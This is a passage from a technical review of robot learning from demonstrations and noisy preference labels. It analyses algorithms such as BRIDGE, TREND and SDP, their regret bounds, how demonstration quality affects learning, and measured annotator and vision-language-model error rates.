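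TREND uses the fewest demonstrations relative to the difficulty of its setting, which combines random starts with heavy label noise. It also provides the least information about how the number of demonstrations affects the results.

### Using demonstrations to narrow the search

BRIDGE, the algorithm by Macuglia and colleagues, comes with a formula that links the number of demonstrations to the quality of later learning. The theory covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions, and episodes of fixed length. It also assumes that an episode's total reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in DemPref. The algorithm works like this:

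1. It clones the expert's policy from n demonstrations. From the same recordings it estimates where each action leads.
2. It draws a boundary around the cloned policy, wide enough that the expert's own policy very probably lies inside, and discards every policy outside.
3. In each round it picks two of the remaining policies whose comparison would tell it most, runs each of them once, and asks the annotator which run was better.
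4. It updates the feature weights and drops any policy that can no longer be the best.

The demonstrations never enter the loss that fits the weights. They limit which policies BRIDGE considers, and therefore which comparisons it asks for.

A boundary needs a measure of distance between policies, and BRIDGE uses the Hellinger distance. It compares how often two policies produce each possible trajectory τ:

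$$D^2 = 1 - \sum_{\tau}\sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}$$

P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities of trajectory τ under the two policies. Suppose there are only two ways to open a drawer. If one policy uses the first way in 90% of episodes and the other in 50%, the distance between them is about 0.32. The maximum distance is 1, for two policies that never produce the same trajectory.

The boundary lies at this distance from the cloned policy:

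$$\text{Radius} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{H\left(1+\frac{2\alpha}{\gamma_{\min}\sqrt n}\right)}\right)$$

$$\alpha = \sqrt{4S\ln(2A/\delta)}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{4S^2A\ln(2nH/\delta)}$$

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and δ the accepted chance that the expert lies outside the radius. The first term allows for error in the cloned policy, and the second for error in the estimate of where actions lead. Both shrink roughly as 1/√n, so halving the radius takes about four times as many demonstrations.

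For a small problem with 10 states and 4 actions, at 95% confidence, α = √(4 × 10 × ln 160), or about 14.2. The first term is 14.2 with one demonstration and 8.2 with three. No two policies are more than 1 apart, so a radius above 1 excludes no policies. The first term alone stays above 1 until there are about 200 demonstrations.

The second term is much larger. If episodes last 10 steps and γ_min (explained below) is 0.1, the whole radius drops below 1 only at around 700,000 demonstrations. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for one to three demonstrations. This isn't evidence against TREND, because such a guarantee has to hold for the worst-case problem of a given size, and a real drawer task is unlikely to be the worst case.

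### The regret bound

Macuglia and colleagues measure learning by its regret, the reward that the learner gives up while it is still finding out what the annotator wants. Write s(π) for the expected total reward of policy π, and π* for the best policy. If BRIDGE tries the policies π¹ and π² in round t, the regret over T rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[s(\pi^*) - \frac{s(\pi_t^1)+s(\pi_t^2)}{2}\right]$$

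For example, if the best policy earns 10 and the two on trial earn 6 and 8, that round adds 3. The main theorem states that, with high probability,

$$R_T \le \tilde O\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt T}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round falls. Demonstrations lower total regret, and for a fixed number of rounds the bound goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

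As n grows, the second part shrinks faster than the first. Over 1,000 rounds, going from one demonstration to three lowers the first part by only 8% and the second by 42%. Lowering the first part by two-thirds takes about 1,000 demonstrations. Because the formula omits the constants, we can't use it to tell which part matters more on a given task.

The proof requires policies inside the boundary to behave alike. If every trajectory's feature vector has length at most B, the average features of any two policies differ by at most 2B. For two policies inside the boundary, Macuglia and colleagues give a limit of 4√2B/√n, which is below 2B only when n is above eight. Their limit seems to omit the constants in the radius, and if so, the true threshold is higher.

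### Rare but necessary states

The remaining symbol, γ_min, is the minimum visitation probability. It is the smallest nonzero probability, across all states, actions and time steps, that the expert is in that state and takes that action at that time. In the second part of the bound, γ_min multiplies n, so halving γ_min doubles the number of demonstrations needed to keep that part at the same value.

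Suppose a drawer sticks in one episode out of 50, and the expert then has to wiggle the handle. Three demonstrations have about a 6% chance of including a stuck drawer, and it takes 149 to raise that chance to 95%. Until a demonstration includes one, the cloned policy has no example of wiggling, and BRIDGE has no data on how a stuck drawer responds.

A cloned policy can also end up in a rare state more often than the expert does. For example, small errors in its grip might make the drawer stick in one episode out of ten, five times as often as in the recordings. The theorem has to allow for this, and the allowance grows as γ_min shrinks, so γ_min also appears inside the radius.

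Somebody choosing what to record should therefore include unusual episodes as well as typical ones. Deliberately recording the stuck drawer is probably worth more than recording a fourth smooth opening. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate selection, though, since it assumes that all demonstrations are independent runs of the expert's policy.

### What happened when BRIDGE ran

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on four simulated problems:

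- a problem with five linked states and episodes of eight steps, with 2 demonstrations
- a walk across a 4 × 4 grid in ten steps, with 10
- Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to bring its tip to a random target, with 20
- Ant, a four-legged walker, with 30

In all four, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret, averaged over 20 runs, than both behaviour cloning alone and a method that relied on comparisons.

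That second baseline partly depended on demonstrations. On the grid, it searched the policies that had survived BRIDGE's filter, plus enough random ones to make 1,000. The arm and the walker have too many possible policies to list, so the candidates were the cloned policy and copies of it with small or large random changes. The baseline seems to have searched the same pool. The experiments therefore mostly test whether narrowing the search helps once demonstrations exist, rather than whether to record any.

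The labels were also easy to learn from. On the arm and the walker, the annotator always preferred the run with the higher true reward, and gave ten answers about each pair of policies. The theory covers the errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but not additional flipped labels like those TREND was tested on.

Wrong preference labels can't move BRIDGE's first boundary, which comes from the demonstrations alone. They would slow the search inside it, by a factor of about 25 for near-ties at 40% noise, according to the (1 − 2ε)² rule. Starting with a smaller set of policies should therefore save more labels than it would with a reliable annotator, but nobody has proved or tested this for BRIDGE.

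### More demonstrations, and worse ones

On the grid, Macuglia and colleagues varied the number and quality of demonstrations. To lower the quality, they gave each of the expert's recorded actions a 10% or 20% chance of being replaced with a random one. The table gives the percentage of policies that remained after the filter, averaged over 100 runs.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
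|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

With a clean expert, the returns from additional demonstrations diminished, but only after a slow start. The first ten demonstrations ruled out almost no policies, the next 70 reduced the share remaining to 29%, and another 920 reduced it to 8%.

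Macuglia and colleagues describe the fall from 99.9% to 8.0% as roughly in line with 1/√n. The decline between 80 and 1,000 demonstrations fits this rule well, but between 20 and 80 the set shrinks by a factor of 3.2 rather than the predicted 2. The rule applies to the radius, and the number of policies inside a boundary needn't shrink at the same rate.

These figures can't come from the theorem's own radius. On a grid of 16 states, the first term of that radius alone is still about 2 with 80 demonstrations, so it would not have excluded any policies. BRIDGE must have used a smaller radius here, without the theorem's guarantee that the expert lies inside it. In a separate test on Reacher, shrinking the radius improved performance up to a point, but beyond that it excluded good policies and regret rose.

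Adding more demonstrations didn't make up for poor quality. When 10% of the actions were replaced with random ones, 1,000 demonstrations narrowed the search no further than 80 did. At 20%, the filter did very little, however many demonstrations there were. Eighty clean demonstrations were far more useful than 1,000 with 10% random actions.

The size of the remaining set doesn't show how well the robot performs, so Macuglia and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations on Reacher and measured regret. More demonstrations gave lower regret. BRIDGE used the comparisons only to choose among candidate policies, and it quickly settled on the best one it had. Extra demonstrations therefore helped in this test largely by producing a better clone, which led to better candidates.

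### Why practice can need far fewer

Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025), in *Fill in the Blanks*, give a simpler formula that helps explain the gap between the theory and TREND. Their learner receives a reward only when it succeeds, and uses demonstrations to set its first estimates of how promising each action is. They ask how likely the learner is to make a wrong move in a random state.

One example is a 3 × 3 grid with four possible moves. Without a demonstration, the learner moves at random and is wrong 75% of the time. A demonstration passes through five of the nine squares. On those squares, the learner follows the expert except for occasional exploration, and is wrong 7.5% of the time. The average error rate over all nine squares falls to 37.5%.

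In this formula, a demonstration lowers the error rate only by covering squares that earlier ones missed. If each new demonstration passed through a random five of the nine squares, two would lower the average error rate to about 21% and three to about 13%. The first would lower it by 37.5 percentage points, the second by about 17 and the third by about 7. In a much larger world, where one demonstration covers 1% of the states, three would cover just under 3% and the error rate would barely change.

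Yet Basiri Azad and Boedecker found that even one demonstration helped, especially in larger and more complex environments. The formula gives every state equal weight, but a learner that starts by following the expert spends most of its time near the expert's path. It rarely visits the states that no demonstration covers, so not knowing about them does little harm. For example, a robot arm could strike the table in thousands of ways, but a policy that goes to the drawer handle never has to learn about most of them.

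This reasoning suits TREND's continuing behaviour cloning, which keeps the policy close to the recordings. It weakens as the starting positions vary more, because the robot then begins some episodes away from any recorded path. This dependence on starting positions may partly explain why a single demonstration can help so much on a fixed task with a real arm, although AutoSERL also intervenes automatically during training to keep the robot on course.

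### Where returns diminish

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* gives the clearest recent figures from robotics. Its scores on the three tasks, Lift, Can and Square, are presumably success rates in per cent.

| Demonstrations | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.0 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| 0 | 32.7 | 64.7 | 51.3 |
| 40 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 56.7 |
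| 120 | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 |

On Lift and Can, 40 demonstrations gave nearly all the benefit of 120. On Square, the first 40 added about 5 points and the next 80 added about 15, so the gain per demonstration had not started to fall. Using only 40 on Square loses almost half of the improvement over the starting policy, though the paper calls this loss moderate. The number needed varies by task, and it is hard to tell whether a given number is enough without trying more.

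Even in the row with no demonstrations, the procedure that generates the preferences used a fixed set of reference demonstrations, which influenced the labels. The row therefore shows the effect of omitting demonstrations only from the training data. On Lift, this left the policy worse than before.

No number of demonstrations between 0 and 40 was tested, so the table also can't show whether three would have produced much of the gain. The Atari and DemPref experiments suggest that the first demonstration often does.

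DemPref gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. For their study with a real robot arm, Bıyık and colleagues chose the amounts of feedback so that a simulated learner came about equally close to the true reward with five demonstrations alone as with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Each of the four extra demonstrations therefore replaced about four comparisons, whereas the first had saved about ten on the simulated version of the task. The estimate is approximate because the two systems learn differently.

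More demonstrations don't remove the need for labels. In the four Atari games where demonstrations helped most, extra labels still raised scores when demonstrations were available.

Researchers can also generate extra training data from each recording. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) does this using symmetries, much as one could mirror a grasp on the left of a table to get one on the right. The method works with 2 demonstrations on a benchmark that originally supplied 80, and with 10 instead of 1,000 for surgical grasping. Two rotated and mirrored recordings may cover as many starting positions as a dozen unaltered ones, so the number of recordings alone can be misleading.

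### The effect of label noise on the number

None of these studies varied the number of demonstrations and the share of wrong labels together. TREND's main experiments varied only the share of wrong labels. The studies that varied the number of demonstrations either used labels that had not been deliberately flipped or generated the labels automatically.

The reward model learns less from noisy labels, so the policy has to rely on demonstrations in a wider range of situations, which may require more of them. But if a demonstration mainly serves to get the robot's hand onto the hammer, one may be enough at any noise rate, and the remaining effort is better spent on labels or a filter.

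An experiment could settle this by running TREND on the hammering task with 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 demonstrations at 0%, 20% and 40% label noise, once with a fixed starting position and once with random ones. If performance levels off at the same number of demonstrations with 40% noise as with clean labels, the demonstrations are mainly helping to start exploration. If it levels off at a higher number with 40% noise, the demonstrations are making up for what the reward model failed to learn from the noisy labels.

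## When do demonstrations fail to help, or mislead?

Demonstrations give a robot a second source of information besides the preference labels, but they contain errors of their own. A one-dimensional example shows how the two kinds of error trade off. In some state, let r be the action that the learned reward favours, d the action that the expert demonstrated, and a the action that the policy settles on. Suppose training minimises

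$$(a-r)^2 + 4(a-d)^2$$

The slope is 2(a − r) + 8(a − d), which is zero when

$$a = \frac{r+4d}{5}$$

Suppose the policy's action is a weighted average of r, the action the learned reward favours, and d, the demonstrated action, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The policy then inherits a fifth of any error in r and four fifths of any error in d. If the right action is 0.5 and the demonstration is perfect, but wrong labels push r to 1.0, the policy chooses 0.6. If the learned reward is perfect but the demonstrator chose 0.3, the policy chooses 0.34, and more preference labels will not bring it closer to 0.5.

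The 4 is TREND's cloning weight, but this is only an illustration. In TREND the reward affects the policy through the critic, whose influence depends on the scale of the rewards, so a weight of 4 needn't give cloning four times as much influence.

The best weight for the demonstration depends on how accurate each source is. If the errors in r and d are independent and average out to zero, the best weight is the mean squared error of r divided by that of d. A weight of 4 is therefore best when the reward's typical error is twice the expert's. Once the expert's typical error is more than about 1.2 times the reward's, a weight of 4 does worse than ignoring the demonstration. Huang and colleagues used the same weight at every noise rate and tried no flawed demonstrations, so their results come from conditions that favour a high weight.

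### Weak experts

Holding the policy close to a weak expert stops it from improving, as happened with the mediocre driver in the Atari game Enduro. More demonstrations from the same expert don't help, because they make a cloned policy copy the expert's flaws more accurately. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, the cloned policy converges to the expert's own policy as the number of demonstrations grows.

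A demonstration can succeed and still contain bad actions. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes this problem on real robots, where a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. If the episode then ends in success, the critic learns to overrate the poor actions that made the person step in. The paper's method, PACT, looks for stretches with poor progress and lowers the critic's estimates there. It sets the size of the reduction by treating the person's correction as preferred to what the policy would have done. Average success rose by 24.5% over five tasks, which is evidence that a success flag alone is a poor test of a recording's quality.

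### Narrow experts and unrecorded states

A skilled expert can also be too consistent. BRIDGE depends on the expert's rarest state and action, whose probability is γ_min, and Macuglia and colleagues describe a small γ_min as the mark of a specialised expert. They prove that if the cloned policy lies within a Hellinger distance D of the expert, it reaches any state and action on the expert's path at most

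$$1+\frac{2D}{\gamma_{\min}}$$

times as often as the expert does. With D = 0.1, this limit is 3 when γ_min is 0.1, and 21 when γ_min is 0.01. A clone of a specialised expert may therefore spend far more time than the expert in situations that the recordings barely cover.

The limit applies only to states that the expert sometimes visits, and a robot can easily end up elsewhere. If it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving the recorded path at each step, it has about a 39% chance of leaving it at least once in a 500-step episode. Off that path, the policy can only extrapolate from the recordings or follow the learned reward, so it may lose the protection from wrong labels when it needs help to recover.

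One established answer is DAgger, in which the expert keeps correcting the robot in the states it reaches. Macuglia and colleagues point out that such an expert is often unavailable, and they use comparisons instead. But BRIDGE searches only near the cloned policy, and its theory assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy. If they don't, the policy the annotator would like most may lie outside the search area, as it can when the radius is too small.

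Another option is to collect corrections as the robot practises. These provide information about states that the initial recordings missed, but someone has to watch the robot. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats each human intervention on a real arm as a preference rather than as an action to copy exactly. In experiments on three tasks, the method still worked when the interventions were coarse or imprecise.

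### When the demonstrator and the annotator want different things

Demonstrations can mislead even when both the demonstrator and the annotator are competent. Suppose the demonstrator pulls a drawer with a force of 0.8 to save time, but the annotator prefers a gentler 0.3. Even with perfectly accurate labels, the policy trained with the loss above settles at 0.7, close to the demonstrator's 0.8. Filtering labels can't fix this because the labels are correct.

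A person's demonstrations and comparisons may also imply different preferences. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that biases affect feedback types differently. Someone who misjudges how a robot arm will respond is likely to give poor demonstrations, because demonstrating requires planning a path, but may still correctly judge which of two finished clips is better.

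Disagreement is harder to detect when the reward model can't represent what the person cares about. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested DemPref with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and then ten preferences. When the model included two task features but lacked a third, the robot performed worse as it received more preferences, because it treated preferences about the missing feature as preferences about the other two. Preferences can correct a demonstration only if the model can represent the correction.

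### How much the expert's competence matters

*Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies demonstration quality in a bandit problem, one of the simplest forms of trial-and-error learning. In each round, the learner picks one of several options and receives a noisy reward. There are no states, so a demonstration is a single choice by the expert and the reward it earned.

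They split competence into two parts. Knowledgeability, λ, measures how well the expert knows the options. The expert's belief v about each option's value differs from the truth by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. Deliberateness, β, measures how reliably the expert acts on those beliefs:

$$P(\text{expert picks } a)=\frac{\exp(\beta v_a)}{\sum_b \exp(\beta v_b)}$$

An expert who believes two options are worth 1.0 and 0.5 picks the one they think is better 92% of the time when β is 5, and 62% of the time when β is 1.

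Errors from an expert's lack of deliberateness resemble random flips in labels. They are separate slips, so they average out over many demonstrations. Errors from a lack of knowledge resemble systematic label noise, because the same mistaken beliefs affect every demonstration and recording more demonstrations doesn't help.

The learners used Thompson sampling. This method keeps a probability for each possible set of option values, draws one set at random every round, and picks the option that is best under it. Hao and colleagues compared three versions:

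- The uninformed learner ignored the demonstrations.
- The partially informed learner used the recorded rewards, but treated the expert's choices as random.
- The informed learner also used the choices, and allowed for the expert's competence when interpreting them.

The experiments used one problem with five independent options and another with 20 options whose values depended on five shared unknowns. Each learner that used demonstrations had ten. The results are averages over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each.

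The partially informed learner gained only a little, almost regardless of the expert's quality. The informed learner had much lower regret, and its advantage grew with the expert's deliberateness and shrank as the expert's knowledge got worse. Most of a demonstration's value therefore came from what the expert chose, and a learner can use that information only if it assumes the expert had a reason for the choice.

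Their theory gives a similar picture for independent options. The main part of its limit on regret over T rounds, with K options, is

$$\sqrt{T f_2\left(\ln f_2+f_1\ln\frac{K}{f_1}\right)}$$

Here f₂ is an upper bound on the expected number of different options in the demonstrations, and f₁ is an upper bound on the probability that the best option is missing from them. A very competent expert picks the best option almost every time, so f₂ is close to 1, f₁ is close to 0, and this part of the regret is close to 0 too. A careless expert picks many different options, so the demonstrations narrow the search very little. The proof requires K to be at least log₂ T, which is about 10 for 1,000 rounds, so it doesn't cover the five-option experiment.

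The evidence applies only indirectly to robotics. A bandit problem has no trajectory for the learner to drift from, and the learner received numerical rewards that steadily corrected its beliefs. If 40% of the preference labels were wrong, this correction would be much slower, and a misleading expert would harm learning for longer.

### Using data that is known to be bad

The worry about weak experts assumes that the robot will copy them. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, instead use bad behaviour to teach the reward model what deserves a low score. Their method, SDP, adds two phases before ordinary preference learning:

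1. A random policy produces 50,000 steps of behaviour, and the program labels every step with the lowest possible reward, usually zero. The reward model trains to predict those labels.
2. The same steps go into the replay buffer, and the policy trains on them while it practises briefly. This produces new behaviour, so the annotator doesn't spend time judging the original flailing.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE and three of its descendants, RUNE, SURF and MRN, on nine simulated tasks. The unmodified algorithms also had access to the random data. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 comparisons and never made results significantly worse. The table gives final results for PEBBLE, averaged over five runs.

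| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |
| Drawer opening | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Door locking | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Window opening | 200 | 34% | 54% (not significant) |
| Two-legged walker (score) | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Four-legged walker (score) | 500 | 350 | 753 |

The gains also appeared with human annotators. Of the sixteen participants, seven gave 40 preferences each for swinging up a pendulum, and twelve gave 48 each for balancing a pole on a cart. SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or learning speed.

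SDP tolerates some wrong automatic labels. On the four-legged walker, it gave zero labels to some random-policy steps that had earned almost the full reward, yet it more than doubled PEBBLE's score. PEBBLE's rescoring of old experience helps, since performance suffered when Muslimani and Taylor left the zeros in the replay buffer.

The zero label works only if most of the data it is applied to is bad. In one test on a running task, the method failed when behaviour from a fully trained policy was labelled zero. Automatic labels that rank the expert first can fail for the opposite reason, by rewarding behaviour that isn't the best. This happened in Breakout and may have happened in Gao and colleagues' D-REX runs. Both kinds of label require knowing in advance how good the behaviour is.

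So a robot can benefit from data that no expert produced. This answers the worry for the reward model, but a random policy can't show the robot how to grip a hammer. A clumsy but successful demonstration doesn't suit either approach well, because labelling it zero undervalues its good steps and cloning it copies its bad ones. The scripted annotator made no mistakes, so the experiments don't show whether SDP helps when labels are wrong. It might, because if the reward model already scores flailing low, a flipped label on a flailing clip would produce a high loss and be easier to filter out.

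### Remedies for flawed demonstrations

The simplest remedy is to lower the cloning weight as training goes on. In the one-dimensional example, a weight of w leaves w/(1 + w) of the demonstrator's error and 1/(1 + w) of the reward's:

| Cloning weight | Demonstrator's error that remains | Reward's error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

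Gradually reducing the weight on demonstrations makes sense if the learned reward improves during training. In Atari, this helped in Enduro but hurt in two games where the policy still depended on the expert. Huang and colleagues didn't try it in TREND. If the preference labels are systematically wrong, the reward may never become good enough to guide the policy without demonstrations.

Limiting how far the policy may stray from the demonstrations, instead of penalising departures, also lets it improve on its expert. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) proposes such a limit, arguing that a penalty can change which policy is best when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the policy may choose any action within 0.2 of the demonstration. If the demonstrator chose 0.3 and an accurate reward favours 0.5, the policy reaches 0.5, whereas the penalty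 held it at 0.34. But if the demonstration is correct at 0.5 and wrong labels favour 1.0, the policy moves to 0.7, further from the correct action than the 0.6 it reaches under the penalty.

Bad demonstrations are harder to filter out when there are only one to three in total. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) scores segments of imperfect demonstrations and clones only those that score above 0.9, along with a set of expert demonstrations. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a reweighting method that finds the best policy only if most of the demonstrations are optimal. With two demonstrations, one bad one breaks that condition. Results look better with larger sets. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) reports high robustness with 50% and 80% imperfect actions, but its learner could also check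 the demonstrations against the environment's true reward, which a robot learning from preferences doesn't have.

Estimating the demonstrator's competence avoids choosing the weight by hand. Hao and colleagues estimated deliberateness from the expert's choices, for example by measuring how concentrated they were. The learner did worse than when it knew the true value, but still much better than without demonstrations. When the true deliberateness was 10, it also beat both simpler learners with any assumed value from 1 to 20. Knowledgeability is harder to estimate, and Hao and colleagues say that a single environment gives too little information to do so. Demonstrations can reveal slips but not a consistent misconception, because ten confident choices of the same bad option look much like ten choices of a good one.

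Other work supports modelling the demonstrator's errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that assuming a perfect demonstrator worked poorly once the demonstrator's actions contained any noise. A known bias can even make demonstrations more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever reward lies beyond it, so the choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows where that reward is.

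The last remedy is to treat demonstrations as a starting belief that comparisons can override, as DemPref does. Bıyık and colleagues describe this belief as informative but imprecise. In the earlier example with two candidate rewards, three misleading demonstrations would put the odds at about 400 to 1 against the true reward. Bringing the odds back to about even would take five clean answers, or 21 answers at 30% noise. A starting belief is safer than a permanent cloning loss when labels are fairly good. At 40% noise, the answers barely move the odds, so neither method would correct misleading demonstrations.

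### Do demonstrations help against systematic noise?

A limited search found no direct test of this question. Such a test would need to compare reward learning with and without demonstrations under systematic label errors, holding everything else fixed. Li and colleagues tested filters against such errors, but did not use demonstrations.

The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' drawer-opening experiment, which used labels from a vision-language model. One demonstration roughly doubled the success rate of a learner that did not filter these labels. The vision-language model's errors probably followed a pattern, but the improvement could have come entirely from imitating the demonstration.

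In the states that the demonstrations cover, the cloning term cuts a systematic error in r to a fifth, just as it does a random one. This works best if the demonstrator and annotator make unrelated mistakes, for example when a person demonstrates and a vision-language model labels. If one person does both and thinks the wrong grip is right, r and d may both be off by 0.2 in the same direction. The policy is then off by the full 0.2, whatever the weight on the cloning term.

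Cloning doesn't correct the reward model, so any systematic error in the model remains when another policy uses it. Automatic labels might correct the error. Suppose an annotator mislabels 90 of 100 pairs that compare an early drawer opening with a late reach for the handle. If the recording includes an early opening, the program could pair it with 100 of the robot's late reaches and mark the expert's clip as better. Correct labels would then outnumber wrong ones for this kind of pair, 110 to 90. But the recording has to cover the behaviour that the annotator misjudges, and someone who knew which behaviour that was could also fix the labels directly.

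A useful experiment would be to run TREND with and without demonstrations at a 20% error rate, once with preference labels flipped at random and once with the errors concentrated on particular kinds of pair. Repeating the runs with some of the expert's actions replaced by bad ones would show how much of TREND's advantage depends on a near-perfect expert.

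## How unreliable is real feedback, and does the result hold outside simulation?

Huang and colleagues chose the noise rates in TREND's experiments themselves and flipped the labels at random. How far their results apply to real feedback depends on how often people and vision-language models mislabel pairs, and which pairs they mislabel.

Measuring an annotator's error rate requires knowing the right answers. Researchers can check a scripted annotator's labels against the simulator's true reward, but for a person's labels they often have only another person's opinion to compare with. They therefore tend to measure agreement, which is a less reliable guide to error because annotators may agree on a wrong answer, or disagree while each correctly reports their own preference.

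### How often people disagree

Annotators rarely disagree when they only have to judge whether a robot finished its task. In *PROVE* (2026), which evaluates robots that move around and handle objects, a second annotator relabelled 1,000 episodes as successes or failures and matched the first on 95.4%. If the two made independent errors at the same rate, each was wrong about 2.4% of the time.

The simulator's success check fared worse. Its verdicts differed from PROVE's automatic evaluation on 8,677 episodes, and annotators who saw neither verdict agreed with PROVE on 95% of these. This suggests that more than 8,000 of the check's verdicts were wrong, although 95% isn't its overall error rate, because the annotators reviewed only disputed episodes. The ground truth in a simulated experiment can therefore contain errors too.

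People disagree more when they grade how well a robot performed a task. *Eval-Actions* (2026) had ten experts each score recordings of robot arms from 1 to 10. The rank correlation between one expert and the consensus of the others averaged 0.91. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an expert would order about 13% of randomly chosen pairs differently from the consensus, slightly above the 5% to 10% error rate Ibarz and colleagues found for their Atari annotators. The rate in preference learning is probably higher, because methods such as TREND pick pairs that are hard for their reward models to rank.

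Disagreements are much larger between a person's preferences and a written formula. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), one annotator compared 1,000 pairs of clips of a simulated drone flying loops. Leaving out ties, the answers agreed only 60.7% of the time with a reward formula the same annotator had written. An experiment that treated the formula as the truth would count 39% of the answers as wrong, which is close to TREND's worst case.

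Merk and colleagues blame the formula, which they say misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. They also acknowledge that an annotator watching a clip can't see the drone's energy use or exact rotation rates. Without a second annotator, we can't tell how much of the 39% comes from a poor formula and how much from poor judgement, so it shouldn't be read as a human error rate.

The camera view can also change people's answers. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people the same 25 pairs of robot paths three times, in virtual reality, in first-person video and from above. They report that the consistency of people's preferences and the policies trained on them differed significantly between interfaces. Participants were also more confident of their judgements in virtual reality than with either kind of video. Some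 apparent annotator noise may therefore come from the display.

### Newer vision-language models

Gemini 1.5 Flash got about 37.5% of TREND's drawer-opening labels wrong. Its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better in *VLM-AR3L* (2026), where it was right more than 70% of the time on every task. The paper compares several vision-language models on 100 pairs of still images per task, from simulators that include Meta-World and a version of Minecraft. Some small open models matched or beat that on particular tasks but were less reliable overall. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, scored 90% on milking a cow and shearing sheep. With 100 pairs, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

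*Robometer* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on recordings of robots, asking it to choose the better of two recordings from their final frames, with 500 pairs per dataset. A reward model trained for this purpose was 27.0% more accurate on average when the recordings differed in quality. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, GPT-5-mini must have been wrong on at least 27% of those pairs if the lead is in percentage points, or at least 21% if it is relative. Some of these errors may come from showing only the final frame, which can't reveal, for example, that the robot dropped a cup on the way.

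Error rates of 20% to 30% therefore look more typical of these models than 40%. Neither model is among the strongest available, so stronger ones may make even fewer errors. If errors were random, reducing the error rate from 37.5% to 27% would make each label on a near-tie about 3.4 times as informative, by the (1 − 2ε)² rule. TREND's filter is also less valuable at lower error rates, because it adds far less information at 20% noise than at 40%.

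### The errors don't look like random flips

*PRIMT* (2025) compares vision-language models' labels with those of human experts and finds that the models are generally more accurate when the two recordings in a pair look more different.

Accuracy also depends on the criterion. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL picked the drawn path that matched a user's request 74.4% of the time when the request was about distance from an object, and 63.9% when it was about the style of the path, such as "zigzag". The model chose among several paths, so these figures don't translate directly into error rates for pairwise comparisons. Small models improved by 10 to 57 percentage points after training on a few examples, so some of these errors are easy to remove.

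Errors on similar-looking pairs can be fairly harmless, as in Li and colleagues' pole-balancing test. But in manipulation, two nearly identical images can show different outcomes. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google trained for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put the toy, and only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer. A robot that learned from such scores could stop just short of finishing.

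One way to limit the damage is to use the labels only as hints. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep a separate reward of 1 for completing the task. They use the labels to learn a potential Φ, which estimates how promising each state s is, and add a bonus for each move to a new state s′:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

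Suppose the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.3. Ignoring the discount γ, the robot gains 0.3 and then loses 0.2, for a net gain of 0.1. It can't build up reward by going back and forth, because the gains and losses cancel. The potential is zero at the end of an episode, so the total bonus depends only on where the robot started, and wrong labels can slow learning without changing which policy is best.

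Müller and Kudenko report that labels from small vision-language models sped up learning in Meta-World and a simulated kitchen, even though the labels were less accurate than a larger model's would be. However, the guarantee requires a reliable signal that the task is complete. A simulator provides this signal, but on a real robot someone has to build it. The mistakes in RoboReward suggest that a vision-language model isn't yet a safe choice for this.

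### PrefMoE and conflicting annotators

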